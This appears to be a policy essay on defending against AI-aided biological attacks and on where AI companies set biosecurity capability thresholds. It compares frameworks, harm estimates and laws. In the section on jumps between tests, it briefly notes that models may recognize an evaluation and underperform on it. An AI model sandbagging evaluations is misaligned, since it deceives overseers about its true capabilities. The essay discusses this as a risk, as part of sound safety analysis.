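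Cleaner air costs more upfront because it requires installing and maintaining equipment in a very large number of rooms. At an assumed $500 a room, ten million rooms would cost $5 billion, plus electricity and replacement filters. The filters would also prevent some colds and flu every winter, so part of the spending would be worthwhile even without an attack. Hospitals already clean the air in operating rooms and isolation wards, but most schools, offices and homes have nothing comparable.

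Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, think AI makes it harder for defenders to catch up, because a better model can spread quickly whereas physical defenses have to be built. They are right about the speed, but a new model does not make existing filters obsolete. A filter that removes airborne particles today will also remove particles carrying an AI-designed virus. Defenders can therefore catch up gradually on airborne threats if they start early enough.

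### Faster drugs and vaccines

Drugs and vaccines can reduce the attacker's advantage in speed, but usually for only one pathogen at a time. One way to prepare is to develop prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses. The many viruses known to infect people belong to only about 25 families. If scientists have already tested a vaccine against one member of a family, they may be able to adapt it quickly to another. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the government to fund such prototypes for the families with the most epidemic potential.

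They also recommend preparing for the stages that AI does little to shorten. Major hospitals would keep clinical trial teams and contracts ready, so that a trial could begin without months of negotiation. A reserve of private companies would agree in advance to provide laboratories, computing power and factories in an emergency, much as American airlines agree to provide aircraft to the military. Both arrangements would cost money even in years when nobody used them.

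AI can help design vaccines and drugs, but that may not favor defenders. Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, argues that protein design is neutral between attack and defense. Scientists can design a protein that makes a disease worse about as easily as one that blocks it. Both sides then get better designs, and the attacker keeps the existing advantages in speed and cost. Moulange concludes that neutral tools are not enough to improve the defenders' position.

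It is a good argument against assuming that every medical advance is also a defensive advance. But a tool that is neutral in principle may still help one side more, depending on what each side lacks. Better protein designs will not help would-be attackers much if most of them lack laboratory skill, or defenders if they already have plenty of promising designs and are waiting for trials. Protein design would favor defenders mainly where finding a good design is the slowest part of their work, as it might be for a disease that no vaccine has worked against so far.

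Moulange is equally worried that defenders never use many of the tools researchers build for them. A research group may publish a model to speed up vaccine development without checking whether vaccine developers need it, know about it or can install it. Moulange recommends involving those users early and measuring the results. Researchers have run randomized trials to see how much AI helps novices in a laboratory, and they could run similar trials with professional biodefense scientists. Those trials would provide the evidence about outcomes that programs such as Rosalind Biodefense mostly lack.

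Even a working vaccine may have no buyer. Moulange gives the example of GlaxoSmithKline, which spent 24 years developing a tuberculosis vaccine before largely setting it aside in favor of a shingles vaccine that used the same technology. A company has even less reason to develop a vaccine for an attack that may never happen, so governments probably have to promise to buy it. AI could make vaccines cheaper to design without creating a market for them.

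### Lone attackers and states

Which defenses work best depends on the attacker. A RAND report from August 2026, led by Steph Guerra, proposes nine defenses against AI-enabled attacks, in four groups: managing access to information, disrupting access to materials, detecting signs of misuse, and deterring people from trying. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes the six types of attacker the researchers considered, from a poorly resourced individual or small group to a state whose AI and biology capabilities are close to those of the United States.

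They found that attackers who are easier to block tend to be harder to deter. A lone attacker with little training may fail without a helpful AI model or a supplier willing to sell the materials. An ideologically driven group may not care about punishment. A state can train its own scientists and make its own materials, so blocking it is mostly unrealistic, but other states can deter it.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an attacker values a successful attack at 10 units and would lose 20 units if identified and punished. With a 50% chance of success and a 20% chance of being identified, the attack is worth 5 − 4, or 1 unit. If better defenses cut the chance of success to 10% and raise the chance of identification to 60%, the attack is worth 1 − 12, or −11 units, and a calculating state would not attack. For someone who does not fear punishment, the value falls from 5 units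 to 1 but stays positive, so that person may still attack, although with a much lower chance of success.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call their strategy *deterrence by resilience*. The aim is to make adversaries less confident that a biological attack will succeed, spread widely or give them an advantage. A country that can contain an outbreak quickly is a less attractive target. According to Axios, the RAND report also treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence. Preparedness also reduces the harm if deterrence fails or if the outbreak was an accident.

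Punishment requires *attribution*, which means working out whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, and where it came from. Moulange thinks attribution clearly favors defenders, because it makes attackers worry about being traced and gives them no new way to cause harm. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want to turn FELIX, a US intelligence research program for recognizing signs of genetic engineering, into a permanent service. But the evidence has to convince other governments as well as scientists. Years after COVID-19 appeared, people still disagree about how it started, and a state that expects a similar dispute may not be deterred much.

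Combining warning signs may be the most useful new measure in the RAND plan against lone attackers and small groups. An AI company might notice odd questions, a DNA supplier an odd order and a government agency an odd purchase, each of which usually has an innocent explanation. Suppose each organization has a warning sign that appears for half of attackers and 1% of innocent people, independently of the others. Among a million innocent people, each sign alone would flag 10,000. Requiring at least two of the three signs would flag about 300 and still catch half of the attackers. Investigators could examine 300 people much more carefully than 10,000.

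Sharing such information also reduces privacy, and scientists may avoid legitimate work on dangerous pathogens if it puts them on a list. Companies and agencies must agree on what counts as a warning sign and whom to tell. Joshua and colleagues say that Sentinel Bio is looking to develop ways to report signs of misuse to law enforcement, which they see as an increasingly crucial complement to refusals and access controls.

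The RAND and Harvard plans largely cover different stages. The RAND plan concentrates on preventing the release of something at least ten times as bad as COVID-19 and leaves most of the response to others. The Harvard plan continues through detection, treatment and recovery, and also covers natural outbreaks. A government would need both, since prevention could fail against a state and even a good response may come too late for many people.

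The biggest weakness of both plans is probably how long they would take. The hardest of RAND's nine defenses would take more than four years to build, and several would work less well if the United States acted alone. AI models improve substantially in a few months, and open models have recently caught up within about a year. Guerra told Axios that most dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed", so there may still be time to start. But after a workshop, CGSR, a security research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reported that many experts think the United States is more vulnerable to biological threats than ever before (CGSR, 2026).

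### How far the comparison with software holds

People often compare biological defense with computer security, where AI may help defenders more than attackers. Finding a software flaw is much of the work of fixing it. Programmers can search their code before attackers see it, and can often use the same AI to find a flaw, write the fix and test it. An update can then reach millions of computers within days at almost no cost per copy, and the developer can usually reverse one that causes problems.

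AI could also plausibly help attackers more than defenders in computer security. Some hospital equipment and factory machinery runs on old software that nobody updates. Announcing a fix reveals the flaw to attackers, who can then target anyone slow to install it. If 95% of a million computers get an update in the first week, 50,000 are still exposed. Defenders also have to keep their systems running while they repair them, whereas attackers usually don't care what they break. AI will therefore probably make well-maintained systems safer and neglected ones more vulnerable, and the overall result depends on how many organizations have each kind.

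Biological defenders face a harder problem than the defenders of a neglected computer system, for which a fix at least exists. Nobody can rewrite a human body the way a programmer rewrites code, so developing a cure is a separate and much slower task, and some people will refuse it. In the example outbreak, a software fix that takes two weeks would arrive after three and a half doublings, when there were 11 times as many cases. A vaccine that takes 100 days would arrive after 25 doublings.

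The comparison therefore works well for the attacker's choice of time and target, but poorly for the speed of repair. It also leaves out an advantage that defenders have in biology. If each case would otherwise infect three people, making two thirds of the population immune would stop the outbreak from growing, which also protects many unvaccinated people. Updating other computers does little to protect an outdated one, except against programs that spread by themselves.

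Pathogen-agnostic measures such as air filters can protect people from pathogens that defenders haven't identified. This is difficult to match in software because a programmer usually has to know about a flaw to fix it, although some general protections limit the damage from unknown flaws.

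## Where capability thresholds should sit

While governments build up biological defenses, each AI company must decide where to set its capability thresholds. Attackers may get real help before safeguards exist if a threshold is too high, while biologists lose a useful tool for little gain in safety if it is too low.

### What a threshold has to measure

If attackers need an advantage in only one area, companies should test for the particular abilities that attackers lack, because an average score can hide them. Suppose one model scores 50% on nine dangerous tasks and 100% on a tenth, while another scores 60% on all ten. The second model has the higher average, 60% against 55%, but an attacker who is stuck on the tenth task would want the first model. Companies also need to test the steps of an attack that attackers find hard, since help with an easy step changes little.

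A threshold should also specify who gets the help, since a trial with undergraduates provides very little evidence of how much the same model would help an expert team.

Testers will also miss some routes. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of having each of ten dangerous abilities. If the company tests for eight and finds none, there is still about a 10% chance that the model has at least one of the other two. A company that waits for proof of danger will sometimes release a dangerous model, so it needs a safety margin.

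Measurement error is another reason for a margin. Anterola and colleagues report that in Anthropic's trials, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as people without it. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just short of the twofold level that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic gave no confidence intervals. If the standard error were 0.2, there would be about a 44% chance that the true figure for Opus 4.5 was above 2. To keep that chance below 5%, Anthropic would have to act when the measured figure reached about 1.67, which Opus 4 had already passed.

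Safeguards should also depend on how the company releases the model, because the same ability is much more dangerous in a file anyone can download than in a system only employees can use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* takes this approach, with isolation during research, close monitoring once staff use a model, and protection against large-scale misuse after release.

### The three companies' biological thresholds

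Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) each have two levels for biology. These levels also cover chemical weapons and, in Google's framework, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Level | Who gets help | Type of threat | Baseline | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | None given | Filters, access controls, protection against theft of the weights |
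| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team with recent PhDs | New weapons at least about as harmful as COVID-19 | The best AI models of 2023 | Equally strong protections for more uses, plus advice to policymakers |
| Google, tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | Attacks with significant but not severe harm | No generative AI | Safeguards and a review of the remaining risk |
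| Google, critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Extra expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI | The same, plus a safety case and stronger security |
| OpenAI, High | Novices | Known threats | Tools available in 2021 | Safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model can do all the work itself | Highly dangerous new threats | None given | Stronger safeguards, including during development |

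Whether a model crosses a capability threshold can depend heavily on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose ten successive models each raise an attacker's chance of success by 20% over the previous model. Each increase looks small, but together they multiply the chance by about six. A company that compares every model with the tools of 2021 will notice this increase, but if it compares each one with last month's models, it may never find that a model crosses its threshold. However, a fixed baseline doesn't show how much harm one more release would add.

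The consequences vary more than the definitions do. At its lower level, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards. At its critical level, Google must write a *safety case*, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI must secure a High model before deploying it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

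Google recommends only moderately strong security for model weights at its critical level. It accepts that a leak could be very damaging, because defenses against these weapons are hard to build. But it reasons that the people who would gain most from the model probably couldn't steal it. This overlooks that a more capable thief could steal and publish the weights.

OpenAI's definitions may change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising its framework.

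### Which models have reached them

Anthropic first treated a model as reaching its lower threshold in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. It did so as a precaution because its tests could not rule out the danger. The company kept the classification for later models, including Claude Opus 5.5 (*System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, September 2026).

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. Under the current wording, this means the company does not think the model can replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic also admits that its current models might meaningfully assist a sophisticated user, which is compatible with that judgment because a model can help a team without replacing its best scientist. When Anthropic made the same judgment about the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, one finding was that no single plan in its trial was both greatly improved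 by the model and likely to succeed.

OpenAI has reasoned similarly. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met the High threshold for biology, but it applied the safeguards anyway. It also treated GPT-5.5 as High, and said its biology tests of that model ruled out the Critical level. In November 2025, Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached Google's critical level.

Anthropic seems to have used a different standard of proof at each level. Uncertainty was enough for it to treat Opus 4 as over the lower threshold. But it did not treat Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 as over the higher threshold, even though it found it "less clear" that it could rule that threshold out. One possible defense is that stricter safeguards against experts would also hinder many more legitimate researchers. However, a mistake at the higher level could be far worse, which is a reason for a larger safety margin there.

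### Expected harm as a common scale

Companies with different thresholds can reach different decisions about models with similar abilities. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI classified it as High for cybersecurity. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten, but crossed no formal threshold because Anthropic's policy had none for cybersecurity.

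In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum, which any company could exceed. Starting from expected harm, they take each type of attack, subtract the figure without AI from the figure with it, and add up the differences:

added harm = Σ (*N*₁ × *P*₁ × *h*₁ − *N*₀ × *P*₀ × *h*₀),

where *N* is attempts per year, *P* is the chance of success and *h* is the damage per success, with AI (1) and without it (0). Suppose there are 100 attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of doing $1 million of damage. Expected harm is $10 million. If AI raises the number of attempts to 150 and the chance of success to 12%, it rises to $18 million, so AI adds $8 million.

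They then multiply the added harm by a number that depends on how the model is released. The multiplier is 1 for ordinary public access to a hosted model. The table shows their results for cyberattacks that use a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

| Form of release | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access to a hosted model | 1 | $67.9 billion |
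| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Trusted access | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Use inside the company only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The multiplier for trusted access is lowest for unskilled criminals, who would rarely pass an identity check, and highest for states, which can pose as legitimate customers. The figures are meant to illustrate the method. Total cybercrime losses of $500 billion a year come from a published estimate with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, but the authors assumed the split of those losses among types of attack, how much AI adds to each, and the multipliers.

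Anterola and colleagues compare the $67.9 billion with $1 billion, the damage from a single incident that counts as catastrophic under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. They use the $1 billion only as a rough guide. The two numbers measure different things, since most of the $67.9 billion comes from a huge number of small crimes.

The estimate has limited use as a rough guide because it barely distinguishes one recent model from another. By the same method, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion a year. The paper sensibly bases its proposed cyber threshold instead on when a model first completes the whole simulated attack with a fixed amount of computing.

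The multiplier also doesn't account for how long the harm lasts. Suppose a company discovers after a year that its hosted model is dangerous and fixes it, while an open copy stays in use for five years. With a multiplier of two, the open model does ten times as much harm over the five years, not twice as much. In biology, where one successful attack could be catastrophic, a developer should consider the whole period.

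### Why biology has no number yet

The formula works for biology in principle, but Anterola and colleagues could not fill in its values. Cybercrime is common enough for researchers to count attacks, measure losses and correct a bad estimate. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody has reliable data on how often people attempt them, how likely an attacker is to complete every step, or how much damage a modern success would do. Experts can estimate all three, but there is no record of attacks to check their estimates against.

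The tests are also incomplete. Anterola and colleagues looked for a biology test that the best models have not already mastered, that several organizations have validated, and that covers a whole attack, but found none. Models already do extremely well on some tests of planning knowledge, while researchers have much weaker evidence about whether models help with hands-on physical work.

The authors describe what a future threshold would look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each step, with a range of uncertainty, and a computer would combine the estimates in many simulated scenarios. Stronger safeguards might be required if the 90th-percentile result was at least a doubling of the chance of success, meaning a 10% chance of a gain that large, and if the gain came from the steps that are currently hardest. This is a reasonable way to build in a safety margin, but the expert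 estimates it needs do not exist yet.

Righetti's estimates show how much the required strength of safeguards could vary. In the central estimate, AI that coaches attackers adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. If society were willing to accept 50 added deaths a year, safeguards would have to reduce the added harm to about 0.4% of its unrestricted level. But Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%. The bottom of the range equals the central estimate without advanced AI, so there might be no added risk for safeguards to prevent. At the top, AI adds about 15 times as much risk as in the central estimate, and the acceptable share of the added harm falls to about 0.03%.

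That range is far too wide for a precise legal limit. The uncertainty is not a reason for companies to wait for better data before adding safeguards, since the estimates could just as easily be too low. For now, a threshold in biology probably has to depend on whether a company can make a convincing case that a specific kind of attacker would not get significant help.

### Whether benefits should count

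The $67.9 billion total leaves out any help the model gives defenders. About 73% of it, or $49.65 billion, comes from common attacks such as phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware. Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most mature against these attacks, so they recalculate the total assuming defenders use AI to offset part of that harm.

| Share of harm from common attacks that defenders offset | Added harm per year |
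|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |
| All of it | $18.25 billion |

The total added harm stays far above $1 billion a year even under generous assumptions about defense. If defenders stopped every common attack, they would still have to prevent about 95% of the added harm from advanced attacks to bring the total below $1 billion. Total losses are uncertain, but even if they were $100 billion instead of $500 billion and defense offset 75% of the added harm, the model would still add about $6 billion a year.

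The form of release matters much more than the credit for defense. Offsetting 75% of the harm from common attacks cuts total harm by a little over half, while moving from public to trusted access cuts it about 200-fold. The 200-fold figure depends on multipliers that nobody has measured. If the true multipliers were a bit more than three times as large, the harm under trusted access would also exceed $1 billion. Companies could reduce this uncertainty by letting auditors measure how often impostors get through their checks.

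Google already mentions defense in its thresholds. It thinks automated cyber defense could limit the damage from a leaked model, so it sees little reason to pay for the highest levels of security. It considers defenses against biological and similar weapons hard to build, yet it recommends the same level of security for those risks as for cyber risks, so the difference in defenders' prospects has apparently not affected its recommendations.

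A broader objection is that thresholds are based only on harm and leave out what people lose when a company restricts a model. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs' *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) argues that frontier models are needed to respond to threats such as future outbreaks. A company that stops its model from helping with biology in order to prevent a pandemic could also delay a drug needed in a different one.

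The best reply is to weigh benefits when choosing the safeguard instead of when deciding whether the model is dangerous. Suppose one filter blocks 95% of dangerous help and 30% of harmless biology, while another blocks 90% of dangerous help and 2% of harmless biology. Suppose also that each percentage point of harmless biology allowed through saves five lives a year, and that blocking a given share of dangerous help prevents the same share of deaths from attacks.

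| Deaths a year from attacks without a filter | Total deaths with the strict filter | Total deaths with the lighter filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 110 |
| 10,000 | 650 | 1,010 |

The lighter filter is better if the danger is moderate, and the strict one if it is severe. If the company had subtracted the medical benefits from the expected harm at the start, it might have concluded that the model was safe and used neither filter. It would then have failed to prevent most of the harm, even though it could have done so while keeping most of the benefits.

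Current policies allow companies to weigh a model's benefits against its risks. Anthropic has to explain in its regular risk reports whether the benefits justify the risks, and Google wants its safeguards to be proportionate. But neither policy has a method for weighing the two, so an outsider can't easily tell whether a company has balanced them well. Companies could help by publishing how often their filters block harmless research.

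### Vague wording

Words such as "significantly", "severe" and "acceptable" leave a lot to the company's judgment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies on 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The review predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and covers written commitments, so actual practice could be better or worse. But a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could avoid some of the vagueness.

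Anthropic ran into this problem with its own wording. In April 2026, its higher threshold applied to models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make new weapons. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.7 and many other models already met this threshold if it was read literally, but that the literal reading did not match the risk it was worried about. In May, it changed the threshold to cover models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

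The new wording is clearer, and it fits the asymmetry well because it is about the one thing a capable team might lack. It also means a model must be able to do much more before the threshold applies, and Anthropic adopted it after deciding that current models met the old wording. But the damage now only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse, whereas before it had to be far worse. An outsider can't tell from the text whether the threshold has become stricter overall.

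Anthropic defends flexible wording on the grounds that it cannot predict which tests will matter for future models. That is fair, since a threshold tied to a particular test becomes useless once every model passes it. But companies could keep the definition general and still announce, before testing each model, which results would count as crossing the threshold. They could also name an outsider to check the decision. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and would like third parties to judge them eventually.

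### Jumps between tests

A threshold gives little protection if a model passes it before anyone notices. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, an upcoming model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

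This is some evidence for the thresholds, because OpenAI noticed the change before release and strengthened its safeguards. It also shows how little warning a company may get. The warning might be even shorter in biology, since a laboratory trial takes months and written tests may miss the ability that matters. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgment about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in capability in advance. Models may also recognize a test and underperform on it.

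Google sets an alert threshold low enough to give a warning before a model reaches the dangerous level. If an ability doubles every four months and the company tests for it every six months, the ability can grow about 2.8-fold between tests, so the alert should come at roughly a third of the dangerous level. This works for steady growth, and Google can test more often if progress speeds up. It would not catch a tenfold jump from one model to the next, so companies also need to test each new model before they release it.

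Companies are starting to look for dangers they haven't thought of. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test of whether a model can invent new methods in computational biology. OpenAI reasons that creativity could open up dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate. Because the test uses ordinary scientific problems, a high score would be a reason to look more closely but wouldn't prove that the model is dangerous.

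### When rivals have weaker safeguards

Companies also consider what attackers can get elsewhere. If another public model is as capable as Google's but has weaker safeguards, Google regards its own release as less likely to add much risk. OpenAI's framework uses a similar idea of marginal risk.

The danger is that safeguards only get weaker. Suppose five companies have equally capable models and one of them has poor filters. The other four each conclude that their own filters prevent very little, and relax them. If the first company then improves its filters, attackers still have four permissive models to choose from.

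However, the clauses respond to a real problem. In Commey's model, a restriction mostly hurts defenders if attackers can quickly find a substitute. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

For this reason, Anthropic's policy since February 2026 separates what it thinks the whole industry should do from what it will do alone. The gap is large for models that could help create new biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect these models even from well-resourced attackers, but promises only to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that this minimum holds whatever competitors do, so a careless rival would not give Anthropic a reason to drop its biological filters.

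Some of Anthropic's clauses work in the other direction. If the company has a clear lead, it promises to delay a model until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If all its main rivals have strong protections, it promises to match those protections. But both promises cover only models that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research, so they would not apply to a model that was dangerous only in biology.

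A clause that lets a company relax a safeguard because of a rival's model is easiest to defend when the company can reverse the decision. The company should first show that the rival's model is equally good at the specific dangerous task and that attackers can actually use it, and should restore the safeguard if that model becomes unavailable or safer. Anthropic already has to publish a comparison with competitors, and get approval from its board and a separate oversight trust, if such reasoning plays a major role in going ahead despite high risk across the industry. A company can't restore safeguards on open weights after publishing them, so a rival's carelessness is a much weaker excuse for releasing them.

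### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can show that it complies by signing the Act's code of practice, which requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets certain risk management standards.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from models they use internally. These risks include an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, which is much less harm than the pandemic-scale harm in Anthropic's higher threshold. A company could therefore stay below its own threshold and still have a risk that the law covers.

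OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company applies its practices to both laws. When OpenAI (2026) published it in May, the company wrote that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The laws have therefore done more to make companies explain their thresholds than to move them.

Neither law sets a level of biological capability at which every company must add the same safeguards. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own framework, although what counts as a violation is unclear. This could discourage specific promises, because a company that promises to block a certain share of dangerous requests is easier to fine than one that promises "appropriate" safeguards. A common minimum would reduce the incentive to be vague, but regulators would need the power to inspect the evidence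 and penalize companies that fell short. Until then, companies will mostly decide for themselves when a model has reached the threshold for more safeguards.
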